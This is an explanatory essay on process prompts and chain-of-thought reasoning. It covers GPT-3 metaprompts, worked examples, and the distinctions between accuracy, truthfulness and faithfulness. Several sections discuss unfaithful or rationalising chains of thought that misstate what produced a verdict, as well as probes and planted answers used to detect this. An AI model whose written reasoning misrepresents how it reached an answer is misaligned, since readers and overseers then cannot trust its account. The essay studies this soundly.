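# Prompting language models for truth-seeking processes instead of answers

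## Asking for a process instead of an answer

Most prompts that contain a question ask for the answer. Others ask the model to work towards the answer first, by splitting the problem into steps or going through the options one by one. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) made an early case for such prompts in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, based on experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3. They argued that reasoning tasks need prompts that steer the model's computation into "truth-seeking patterns", and that the model should give its answer only after it has finished reasoning.

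OpenAI's guide for developers, *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022), illustrates the difference with a small example. A juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model was asked how many blue golf balls there are. When the prompt ended with only a cue for the answer, a GPT-3.5 model wrongly replied in one sentence that there were 8, which is the total number of golf balls. When the words "Let's think step by step" followed the cue, the same model wrote five short sentences, which went from 16 balls to 8 golf balls to 4 blue ones.

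The phrase "Let's think step by step" comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which used two prompts in a row. The first prompt elicited the reasoning. The second gave the model the question and that reasoning, followed by a fragment such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with a number.

A model's *verdict* is its final answer, excluding any text before or after it. In *direct answering*, the model gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. A *process prompt* asks the model to work in a particular way before giving a verdict, and the step-by-step reasoning it then writes is a *chain of thought*.

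Process prompts can be much more detailed than "step by step". In another of OpenAI's examples, the model is given five clues from a game of Clue, two of which together place Colonel Mustard in the observatory with the candlestick. Asked directly, the model answered that there was not enough information. When prompted to judge the relevance of each clue in turn, combine the relevant ones, and then pick an option, it chose correctly. This is an example of *decomposition*, which splits a question into subquestions whose answers combine into the verdict. The model handled all the parts in one context here, whereas in *factored decomposition* it answers each subquestion in a separate context that does not show the original question.

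### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again on the longer text. For a question *x* and an output of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

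The model computes each factor in one forward pass, a single run of the text through its stack of layers. Each token can depend only on the tokens before it, so reasoning can influence a verdict only if it comes before that verdict. Reasoning that comes after a verdict can still influence a second one if the model goes on to write it.

The number of layers is also fixed. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), information travels at most *L* steps in one pass through a model with *L* layers. A longer prompt makes the computation wider but no deeper. Depth grows only when the model writes a token and reads it back in. Writing *T* tokens takes *T* passes in sequence, and the tokens carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. In the juggler problem, once "8 golf balls" is in the text, later passes only have to halve 8. Reynolds and McDonell compared giving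 a verdict in the first token to taking an exam without scratch paper.

The model's wrong reply began with "There are", so the number was not literally the first token. This makes little difference, because those two words hold no intermediate result and, as He and colleagues prove, running a model any constant number of times is still a constant-depth computation.

This limit is severe for some tasks, such as multiplying a long list of elements from a mathematical group, a set of operations that combine by a fixed rule. For the 60-element group A₅, a computation of constant depth does no better than guessing once the list is long enough, but writing down the running product after each element in a chain of thought solves the task exactly. When He and colleagues trained small models on such lists, the models solved every length from 8 to 128 elements with a chain of thought, but without one,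 accuracy collapsed once the list was too long for the model's depth.

Ordinary questions are much shorter than that, and a model can do a lot of computation in one pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated an upper bound on how many elementary operations Google's Gemma 3 models could perform in sequence in one pass. The bound was 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. These are limits of the architecture, and a trained model may use far less. So the theory shows that some tasks need written steps, but not whether a given exam question is one of them. Measurements suggest that the type of question matters a great deal. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, found gains of 54 to 68 percentage points on two mathematics tests and less than 5 on two tests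 that rely on recall.

The term "single pass" has also become a little less exact. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" design, which sends each token through the same layers more than once before the model writes the next one. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thought the report was probably right but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. He also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that the limit on computation per token is higher but still there.

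### Accuracy, truthfulness and faithfulness

Discussions of "truth-seeking" prompts can easily confuse three properties that need separate tests. The simplest is *accuracy*, which means that the verdict is right. *Truthfulness* here means that the model does not repeat falsehoods that people commonly believe. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures it with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

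TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "No comment" to every question, without answering any of them correctly. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

The two properties can respond differently to a process prompt because the errors behind them have different causes. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, but the product is 152,643. Lin and colleagues attribute this error to a failure to learn multiplication from the training text. The claim that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis, however, appears in the training text, so a model that imitates the text well will repeat it. In their tests, larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. Writing out steps is an obvious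 remedy for the multiplication error, but it is much less clear why it should help with the knuckle question, since the model learned to write its steps from text that contains the same misconception.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the verdict. A faithful chain of thought can lead to a wrong answer, with the model's mistake visible in the text, and an unfaithful one can lead to a right answer. Faithfulness is hard to judge from the text alone. In OpenAI's Clue example, before choosing the correct option, the model wrote that both relevant clues placed the person with the candlestick in the observatory. Only one of them does; the other says that Colonel Mustard was the only person there. The model may have combined the clues correctly and described them badly, or the bad sentence may have done no harm because the verdict came from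 elsewhere, and the text doesn't show which.

A chain of thought can also be useful without being faithful. Theorems by He and colleagues show that on certain tasks a model cannot beat guessing without the content of its chain, but they don't require the chain to be faithful, or even readable by a human.

### Two claims and three kinds of early commitment

Reynolds and McDonell claim that process prompts raise accuracy. They also claim that a premature verdict turns all the reasoning after it into *rationalisation*, meaning reasoning that supports a fixed verdict instead of helping to determine it. The first claim could be true without the second, because written steps might help simply by adding computation, even if models often recovered from a hasty verdict.

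"Already fixed" covers three different situations, and an experiment on one of them says little about the others.

A prompt can ask for a verdict and then an explanation (*answer-first*), or for an explanation and then a verdict (*reasoning-first*). In answer-first output, the explanation cannot have helped to produce the verdict, because the model writes the verdict first. It is unclear how much answering first lowers accuracy, and how often a model that starts with a wrong verdict goes on to correct it. An experimenter can find out by asking the same questions in both orders.

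A verdict can also come from a *planted answer*, a suggested answer, often a wrong one, that an experimenter puts into the prompt, for instance as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. The model may still reason before it concludes, as Reynolds and McDonell advised, but the suggestion is in its context from the start. Because the experimenter controls the suggestion, a shift towards B has a known cause. If the chain of thought omits that cause, it is missing part of what produced the verdict. Planted answers are therefore a clear test of faithfulness. They are less informative about prompts that contain no suggestion, where the pressure towards a particular answer has to come from the model itself.

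The hardest situation to observe is *internal pre-commitment*, in which the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) determine the verdict before the model writes its reasoning. Researchers look for it with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the coming answer from those activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes on two large open models. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could predict the final answer long before the text revealed it. On difficult science questions, the answer became readable from the activations at about the same rate as it emerged in the text. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the verdict, but it takes further evidence to show that the later reasoning could no longer have changed it.

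A prompt writer can move an early verdict to the end by rewording the prompt and can remove a planted answer by deleting the suggestion, but no wording reliably prevents a model from settling on an answer internally. A planted wrong answer can lead the model to a wrong verdict. When the model has internally settled on the correct answer to an easy question, writing out superfluous reasoning doesn't reduce accuracy, and it misleads only readers who think the reasoning produced the answer.

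### Models that reason without being asked

In 2021 the prompt was the main way to get a model to reason before it answered, but developers now train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought first, whether or not the prompt asks for one. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates the change at OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, to a mid-2023 research project whose first results convinced the company that it could train models to form their own chains of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the method as reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. According to OpenAI, this training teaches models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Anthropic's models work similarly. Its *Prompting best practices* states that thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, although the model adjusts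 the amount to the question and may answer an easy one directly.

Developers have changed their prompting advice accordingly. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for an earlier generation of these models, says that telling them to think step by step is unnecessary and can sometimes make results worse. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. In 2025 Anthropic likewise advised starting with a general instruction to think deeply before prescribing any steps, but it still recommended chain-of-thought prompts when thinking is switched off. This is vendor guidance, not experimental evidence, but both companies agree that the model now supplies much of the process that a prompt once had to.

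The claim about accuracy therefore has two parts that looked like one in 2021. The first is that written reasoning helps at all, and the second is that a process chosen by the prompt's author improves on the one the model would have followed anyway. A large gain on GPT-3 is not evidence for the second. The baseline has also risen, as Pachocki reports that newer models have become much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

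Training of this kind also affects faithfulness, since a chain of thought that reliably leads to right answers may still be a poor account of how the model reached them. Pachocki says that OpenAI has tried to reward the outcome of the reasoning without supervising the reasoning, so that training doesn't directly reward hiding anything in the chain of thought. Such training doesn't directly reward explaining anything to a reader either. Boppana and colleagues suggest that current reasoning models are at best indirectly optimised for communication.

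When a user asks a reasoning model to state its verdict first and explain afterwards, the visible reply follows that order, but the model may have produced a long hidden chain of thought beforehand. The order of the output therefore no longer shows whether the verdict came before the reasoning. To study a verdict that does come first, an experimenter has to use a model without trained reasoning, or one that lets the user turn reasoning off.

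## The 2021 prompts and their worked examples

In 2020 people learned by trial and error how to make GPT-3 reason before it answered, and posted the results on blogs and social media. Reynolds and McDonell drew on these experiments and tried to get the same effect without a human steering the model.

### Dialogues from 2020

Several of the early experiments took place in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game whose paid version ran on GPT-3. On 17 July 2020 the Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted two dialogues from these experiments, in which GPT-3 broke mathematics problems into steps and followed procedures such as brute-force checking (trying candidate answers until one fits). The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, also includes anonymous posts from the forum 4chan from the same year, one of which has a fictional character doing arithmetic.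 In the Atlantic article *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'* (2026), Reisner argues that the AI industry is just copying these gamers' trick. That is a fair description of the prompts, but less so of trained reasoning models.

The best-documented of these dialogues is in Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020). Robertson asked GPT-3 how to sum a list of numbers recursively, by repeating one small operation on an ever shorter list. The model's first explanation started from an empty list. Robertson asked how to select an item from an empty list, and the model replied that you can't. More questions of this sort led to a workable procedure, which splits off the first number, adds it to a running total, and repeats with what is left.

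Robertson then ran the procedure on two instances of GPT-3. One split the first number off the list, and the other added that number to the running total. Robertson carried the results from one context to the other. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, all correct. This was an early factored decomposition, because the adding instance received neither the list nor the original question.

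Robertson also did much more than carry results. In the full run, Robertson regenerated two replies that weren't answers. In an earlier conversation, the model gave 0 plus 4 as 5, and Robertson told it that the answer was 4. The model did worse with larger numbers, giving 115 plus 23 as 1241 after a lesson on carrying digits. One commenter predicted that the demonstrations most likely to spread would be the ones that best hide how much work the human does, although the commenter saw only a little such hiding in Robertson's.

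Reynolds and McDonell objected on practical grounds that nobody can guide the model through a benchmark of thousands of questions. They also thought human guidance was often unnecessary. GPT-3 had been trained on countless worked solutions and had already learned many procedures, so a prompt might only have to signal that it should use one.

### From a phrase to a template

Reynolds and McDonell had benchmarks in mind from the start. On some sections of a large multiple-choice test, GPT-3 scored barely better than random guessing, even though it seemed to know much more when it wrote freely. They suspected that the format was partly to blame, because it forced the model to give its verdict in the first token. They didn't want to change the test questions, so they looked for text they could put around any question.

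The simplest wrappers are the openings of sentences. "For a problem like this," leads the model to identify the type of problem. "This problem asks us to" leads it to restate the task. "Let's consider each of these answer choices" leads it to go through the options, and Reynolds and McDonell recommend it as a way to discourage a premature verdict. None of these phrases contains a procedure, but GPT-3 continued text as a human writer plausibly would, and a human writer would plausibly follow such an opening with one.

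Reynolds and McDonell call such a wrapper a *metaprompt*: general text that becomes a specific prompt when combined with a question. When they added "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" to an analogy question, GPT-3 first wrote a four-step plan for solving analogies. Because the plan was then in the context, it could guide the rest of the output, much as a human-written plan would have.

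A model given only a bare opening may stray from the task, which the paper calls derailment. A fill-in-the-blank template reduces this risk by alternating fixed text with short gaps for the model to fill. The template for multiple-choice questions starts a sentence, "we will analyze each of the options and", which the model completes. The fixed words "Let's begin" follow, and the model continues from there.

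The oddest template, the "expert generator", is a short story in which the narrator types a question into a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer it. The model fills in what sort of expert the question needs and then the expert's name, and the narrator puts the question to that expert. The idea comes from Reynolds and McDonell's general point that GPT-3's predictions cover all the ways any person might continue a text, including people who know nothing about the subject. A story about an expert narrows that range. When the question was why the sky is blue, the model named Carl Sagan and had him explain Rayleigh scattering. The template delays the answer with text about the expert rather than the problem, so it is a process prompt only in a loose sense.

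In a longer web version of the paper's second half, the method gets a more explicit rationale. It works, on this account, only if each thing the model has to write is easier than solving the whole problem at once. There are five kinds of easier sub-task:

- Solving a part of the problem. GPT-3 had memorised single-digit arithmetic but not five-digit arithmetic.
- Proposing a possible solution, which is easier because it doesn't have to be right.
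- Checking a solution that is already on the page. Squaring a number to see whether it is the root you want is easier than extracting the root.
- Writing down information that makes later steps more likely to succeed, for example by spelling out something that the question only implies.
- Managing the work, by laying out a procedure or noting which step comes next. The problem may be new to the model even when the procedure is familiar from its training text.

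Some independent evidence suggests that spelling things out helps. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021), by Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, describes a type of problem on which OpenAI had found that GPT-3 did no better than chance. When a Latitude researcher added an intermediate step in which the model rephrased the inputs, performance rose above chance. Latitude suspected that the model already had the relevant information but didn't use it to predict the next token in a single shallow pass. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2020 prompt by Brockman for Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Its title gives a score of 69%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

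### Getting the verdict back out

Delaying the verdict makes the output harder to score automatically, because the reasoning can be of any length and the model may never state a verdict in the expected form, or at all. Reynolds and McDonell solve this by stopping the model and inserting the words "Thus, the correct answer is", so that whatever it writes next is the verdict.

To decide when to stop it, they use the model's own probabilities. Call the inserted phrase *s*. After each token *t* of the reasoning, the software calculates

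P(s | x, y₁, …, y_t),

the probability that the model would write *s* at that point, given the question *x* and the reasoning so far. Halfway through a discussion of option B the phrase would be an unlikely continuation, and after the last option it would be a likely one. When the probability reaches its maximum, the software inserts the phrase. The web version calls this "counterfactual parsing", since the software keeps measuring the probability of a phrase that the model hasn't written. Kojima and colleagues' second prompt later did the same job more simply, by waiting for the reasoning to end.

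The signal shows when a conclusion would sound natural, not necessarily when the reasoning is complete. It also controls only the final answer. If the model states an answer in its first line, the method can't remove it, and the probability of "Thus, the correct answer is" might well peak there.

### How the prompts did

The web version includes seven outputs on questions with a known answer, and two of them are right. A dash marks a combination the authors did not publish.

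| Metaprompt | f(x) = x*x. What is f(f(3))? | Analogy question | Why is the sky blue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To solve this problem," | 27 (wrong) | A (right) | – |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 27 (wrong) | D (wrong) | – |
| Template that goes through the options | – | rejected A (wrong) | – |
| Expert generator | no answer | – | Rayleigh scattering (right) |

Three of the four metaprompts also received the question of what humanity should do to keep artificial general intelligence aligned. The authors marked the correct answer to that one as unknown. (The expert generator picked Elon Musk, who recommended merging with the machines.)

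### 27 instead of 81

The function f squares its input, so f(3) is 9 and f(f(3)) is 81. With the prompt about splitting the problem into steps, GPT-3 began with one line of algebra:

f(f(3)) = f(3\*3) = 3\*3\*3 = 27

The first equality is correct. The model then only had to square 3\*3, but it multiplied by 3 once more instead. Its next sentence correctly gave f(3) as 9 but concluded that f(f(3)) was 27. The paper prints this output to illustrate a metaprompt and does not mention that the answer is wrong.

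This looks like a clear example of the rationalisation that Reynolds and McDonell warn about a page earlier. (In the web version, the warning is only that this outcome is likely.) By the second sentence, the model only had to square 9, which is easy, but it repeated the 27 that was already on the page.

The other prompt makes this reading less certain. After "To solve this problem," GPT-3 correctly stated that f(f(x)) is the same as f(x)\*f(x), but then equated this with x\*x\*x, although the product is x⁴. It gave its answer only after these steps, by putting in 3, and still got 27. So the model made this mistake even without an earlier answer to match, and the second 27 in the first output may be the same mistake made twice. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to delete the opening line of that output and let the model continue from "f(3) = 9". Neither the paper nor the web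 version reports trying that.

The mistake was also easy for people to miss. In a footnote to a November 2021 correction, one of the two authors admitted to at first mistaking the 27 in the "To solve this problem," output for the right answer. Nobody pointed out the error for months. The author added that GPT-3's faulty reasoning tends to look very human, like the errors of students who aren't good at mathematics. This is a problem for the method's early evidence, which consisted of people reading outputs and judging whether the reasoning was sound.

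The expert generator did worst on this question. It summoned John von Neumann, who stared at the narrator in silence. The narrator asked again, von Neumann stared again, and the text repeated this exchange until it broke off.

### One analogy, three procedures

The analogy question comes from the SAT, the American college admissions test. It gives the pair BRAGGART :: MODESTY and asks which of five other pairs has a similar relationship. The answer is A, FLEDGLING : EXPERIENCE, since a braggart lacks modesty and a fledgling lacks experience. The other options, such as EMBEZZLER : GREED and INVALID : MALADY, pair a person with something the person has.

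The prompt that worked was "To solve this problem,". GPT-3 wrote that a braggart talks too much about himself and that modesty is the opposite of this. It then wrote that it would check each pair, that a fledgling is the opposite of experience, and that this was the answer, without checking the other four pairs. The authors comment that valid reasoning contributed to the result but that, judging by many similar prompts they had tested, GPT-3 would have failed if the correct option hadn't come first.

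The prompt about splitting the problem into steps produced the most methodical output of the three. Following its own plan, GPT-3 identified the original pair as opposites and then went through the options, writing "we have two nouns" for each. It narrowed the choice to A or D. It then eliminated C because a wallflower is not the opposite of timidity, B because an embezzler is not the opposite of greed, E for the same reason, and finally A because a fledgling is "not the opposite" of experience. That left D, whose words are not opposites either.

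The web version attributes the error to repetition. Once the model had written nearly the same sentence about several pairs, that pattern influenced what it wrote next more than any judgement about the next pair did. By the time it reached A, it was very unlikely to break the pattern and call a pair opposites. The authors think it would probably also have done better if it had named the relationship within each option as well as within the original pair. The sampling settings may have contributed, since the paper's examples used a temperature of 0, at which the model always writes the most probable token, and the web version elsewhere lists low temperature as a common cause of loops.

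With the fill-in-the-blank template, GPT-3 correctly judged that a fledgling and experience are opposed in meaning, but it rejected option A for that reason, even though the original pair is opposed too. Under another of the procedures, it had rejected A, the right answer, because it judged that the words were not opposites. The template postponed the final choice but didn't stop the model from rejecting A before it had considered the other options. The authors suggest a prompt that first makes the model state in more detail what the right answer must be like.

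For repetition, they instead propose putting each part of the problem to the model separately, in parallel, so that it has no earlier sentences to copy. *Amplifying GPT-3 on closed-ended questions*, a companion post, tried this with "some success", according to the web version, which gives no figures.

### What these examples can show

Outputs like these can show that something is possible. GPT-3 could write a sensible plan for a type of problem and then carry it out, with no human in the conversation and no solved examples in the prompt, which was worth knowing in early 2021. Failures show less, because another prompt might have worked. The web version quotes Branwen's maxim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

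The worked examples can't show that process prompts raise accuracy. That would require GPT-3's direct answers to the same questions, which the authors don't give, and many more questions. A blind guess on the analogy has a one in five chance of being right, and a model inclined to pick the first option would have been right every time.

The paper's measurements are for translation from French to English. Reynolds and McDonell scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human reference translation. When they reran OpenAI's original prompt without solved examples on a GPT-3 model called Curie, it scored 18.7. A plainer prompt, with just the French sentence and the names of the two languages followed by colons, scored 33.3, compared with 27.9 for OpenAI's format with ten solved examples. On a smaller model, Babbage, the ten-example prompt scored slightly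 higher than the plainer one, 25.1 to 23.5. These scores support the paper's other main argument, that solved examples often just show the model which task to perform. They don't test step-by-step reasoning, because the translation prompts don't ask for any.

Reynolds and McDonell called the paper exploratory and wrote that metaprompts would have to be evaluated on a range of tasks, and ideally on a range of models. The web version also describes a more sensitive measure than reading outputs one by one, which is to keep the question fixed, vary the prompt, and track the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer. A prompt that raises this probability from very low to low is helping, even if every output anyone reads is still wrong.

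## Why an early verdict might spoil the reasoning after it

When Reynolds and McDonell warn that a model will "rationalize" a premature verdict, they cite *Rationalization* (2007), a blog post about human thinking by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality. The post continues an argument from *The Bottom Line*, which he published on 28 September 2007.

### The clever arguer

Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Some signs hint at which one, but none is reliable. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp and perhaps less likely to be shiny. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then lists the signs that favour B above it and leaves out any that favour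 A. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes at the bottom that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

The last lines of the two sheets depend on different things, though the sheets may look much alike and everything on the arguer's sheet may be true. If the stamp had been on the other box, the inquirer would have written a different number, but the arguer's sentence would have been the same because it depended only on the bids. Nothing the arguer then adds above that sentence can change how likely it is to be true.

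*Rationalization* describes this as a difference in direction. An inquirer works forward from the evidence and doesn't know the conclusion until the end, while an arguer works backward from a conclusion already chosen and only has to find out which arguments to write down.

A conclusion written first can still be right. Yudkowsky gives the example of a driver who doesn't want to pay to replace squealing brakes, and so looks for reasons why the car is fine. The driver's safety depends on the rule that produced the conclusion, "Never repair anything expensive", and not on the reasons. If that were a good rule, bad reasons would do no harm. Similarly, a model's immediate verdict can be excellent if a single forward pass is good at that kind of question, and a poor explanation afterwards doesn't make it worse.

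### Two ways to reach an answer

The argument becomes more exact when written with probabilities. Let *q* be the question, *a* the answer and *r* the reasoning. In answer-first output, the model draws the answer from p(a | q) and then the reasoning from p(r | q, a):

p(a, r | q) = p(a | q) × p(r | q, a)

When a model answers a question q before reasoning about it, the probability that it gives answer a followed by reasoning r is p(a | q) p(r | q, a). Summing this over all possible reasoning gives the overall probability of the answer, which is just p(a | q) because the probabilities p(r | q, a) sum to 1. The quality of the explanation therefore has no effect on how often the answer before it is right.

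In reasoning-first output, the model draws the reasoning from p(r | q) and then the answer from p(a | q, r). The probability of an answer is now a sum over all the chains of thought the model might write:

p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) treats chain-of-thought reasoning as this sum. A single run follows only one chain, so the sum gives the model's accuracy over many runs.

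For a single consistent probability distribution, answering first and reasoning first would give the same p(a | q), since the order of multiplication makes no difference. A language model isn't guaranteed to be consistent. When it answers first, it has to estimate p(a | q) with very little computation, whereas a chain of thought spreads the work over many passes. According to Hu and colleagues, reasoning first helps only if modeling the answer directly from the question is harder than either modeling the reasoning from the question or modeling the answer from the reasoning.

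Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could represent any distribution over texts, including one in which correct answers come before their explanations. But training may not produce such a predictor. They built a small task in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write down the path to a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because it requires knowing which path ends at the goal. Each later step follows the only edge that leads onward. During training, the model always sees the correct earlier steps, so it learns to follow edges and never learns to choose a path. Two model architectures failed at the task, although working back from the goal solves it easily. Giving a verdict before its explanation poses a similar difficulty, because the hardest token comes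 first.

The training text matters too. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on a country usually names the capital, and its page on a city usually describes the climate, but the country's page rarely mentions the capital's climate. A model trained on these pages would probably do better if it wrote "the capital of France is Paris" before answering. The paper proves a simple version of this for a chain of variables, where the model sees only neighbouring pairs in training. The idealised learner in the proof spreads its probability evenly over all possible values when asked directly about two distant variables, but its estimate gets closer to the truth when it works through the variables in between.

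They then trained small language models on artificial data with 100 variables. Intermediate steps made the estimates more accurate when the training samples grouped together variables that influenced each other, but made little difference when each sample contained nearly all the variables. Direct estimates were already almost perfect for pairs that had often appeared together in the grouped samples. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help, which suggests the benefit came from the content of the steps and not just the extra computation.

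### What a written answer does to the explanation

The factor p(r | q, a) corresponds to Yudkowsky's backward flow. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(r | q) × p(a | q, r), so it favours reasoning that is plausible in itself and leads to the given answer. If the answer is wrong, the reasoning it favours contains a mistake.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) includes a puzzle that shows how an early answer might spoil the reasoning after it. A pencil costs $2 more than a pen, and one of each costs $2.50. The prompt asks for the price of the pen first and an explanation afterwards. The right answer is 25 cents, which makes the pencil $2.25. The tempting wrong answer is 50 cents, and the easiest way to justify it is to subtract $2 from $2.50. A model that has already written "50 cents" can't delete it, and predicts the explanation partly from that answer. The paper borrows the term "self-delusion"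 for this.

Reynolds and McDonell's claim therefore combines two ideas, that later reasoning can't improve an answer already written and that the answer distorts the reasoning. The first follows from the arithmetic, but the second depends on how a given model behaves. Distorted reasoning lowers accuracy only if something later relies on it, such as a second answer from the model. It can also mislead a reader who uses it to decide whether to trust the answer.

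Reasoning backward from an answer has a legitimate use when the answer is known to be right. Hu and colleagues trained a model to write chains of thought that made known correct answers likely, then had it solve new problems from the question alone. On integer arithmetic with 50 worked demonstrations, it did 63% better than models trained with two standard methods.

### How steps can help or hurt

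Reasoning that comes before the verdict can change it for better or worse. Suppose that a model is right 40% of the time when it answers directly. Given a process prompt, it writes two steps, each of which is right 90% of the time. If both are right, its verdict is right 95% of the time, and if either is wrong, 10% of the time. Both steps are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs, so the accuracy is

0.81 × 0.95 + 0.19 × 0.10 ≈ 0.79,

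or about 79%, nearly twice that of direct answering. With ten steps of the same quality, all of them are right in only 35% of runs:

0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.10 ≈ 0.40

The whole gain has gone. With more reliable steps, it lasts much longer:

| Number of steps | Accuracy if each step is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if each step is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 93% |
| 5 | 60% | 91% |
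| 10 | 40% | 87% |
| 20 | 20% | 80% |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation makes some strong assumptions, including that mistakes are independent and equally likely everywhere. A well-known argument that language models can't produce long correct outputs makes the same assumption. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is fully correct only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that most tokens are nearly certain and that the risk is concentrated in a few key ones. If only 10 of the 100 tokens had a 1% error rate and the other 90 had a 0.01% rate, the text would be correct about 90% of the time.

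The calculation also leaves little room for a model to repair a mistake. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that all the models tested could sometimes notice and correct an error inserted into their reasoning, but every model except R1, a reasoning model, still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. Other evidence suggests that mistakes make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models performed long tasks better when they could see only their most recent turns, which meant they saw fewer of their own past errors. Asking them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

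Finally, the ten steps in the example are each as hard as the original two, but splitting the same problem more finely should make each step easier. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer a theory of this trade-off between the number of steps and their difficulty. They treat answering as a choice among *N* possible answers and argue that the error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe the inputs. If the model instead makes *n* successive choices among *m* options each, the total error is at most n × m^(2/d) times the same constant.

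If *d* = 4, the exponent is one half. With 10,000 possible answers, a direct choice has an error of √10,000 = 100 units. Two choices among 100 options each have a total error of 2 × 10 = 20, and four choices among ten options each have a total of about 13. With fourteen yes-or-no choices, enough to distinguish 16,384 answers, the total rises again to about 20. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), which here is about 7. If there are only four possible answers, a direct choice has a smaller error (2 units) than two yes-or-no choices (2.8).

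The theory assumes, among other things, that the model has been trained equally well for every step. Like the simpler calculation, it implies that more steps aren't always better, and it adds a reason why steps might not be worth taking on small problems.

### A guess is not yet a bottom line

All of this treats the verdict as final. In *Against the Bottom Line*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, the user gRR objected that people don't reason the way Yudkowsky seems to demand. gRR always had an intuitive conclusion in mind before arguing, because an argument with no direction doesn't get anywhere. gRR then looked for reasoning to support the conclusion, checked that reasoning, and changed or dropped whatever was defective. On this view, the early conclusion is mostly harmless, and the danger is that people may stop checking too soon, or replace bad arguments for the conclusion they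 favour without doing the same for the alternatives.

A commenter replied that a conclusion you might still reject isn't a bottom line, because the procedure that produces your belief hasn't finished. What matters is how well the whole procedure works, including the checking. gRR accepted this. A line is a bottom line only if its author refuses to ever change it, or ends up acting on it.

This reply saves Yudkowsky's principle, but it also takes away much of its force as advice about the order of writing. If guessing, checking and guessing again tends to end at the truth, then it is a truth-seeking process, even though it starts with an answer. For a language model, the accuracy that counts is that of the last answer, *a₂*, which can depend on both the first guess, *a₁*, and the reasoning after it:

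p(a₂ | q) = Σ p(a₁ | q) × p(r | q, a₁) × p(a₂ | q, a₁, r),

where the sum runs over all first guesses and all reasoning.

Take the model that answers directly with 40% accuracy, and suppose that its check rejects 80% of wrong guesses but only 10% of right ones. After a rejection it guesses once more, again with a 40% chance of being right. It keeps a correct first guess in 36% of runs. It guesses again in 52% of runs and is right in 40% of those, which adds about 21 percentage points. Its accuracy rises to 57%, and if it went on until a guess passed the check, it would reach 75%. If the check is pure rationalisation and rejects right and wrong guesses equally often, accuracy stays at 40%. (In practice a model will often repeat its first mistake, so the gains would be smaller than this.)

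There are good reasons to expect checks to be informative. Reynolds and McDonell count checking among the easier sub-tasks, and they observed that GPT-3 was much more reliable at noticing errors in a passage than at writing one without errors. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that everything after a premature verdict only rationalises it. A one-line check refutes the wrong answer in the pen puzzle: if the pen costs 50 cents, the pencil costs $2.50 and the total is $3.

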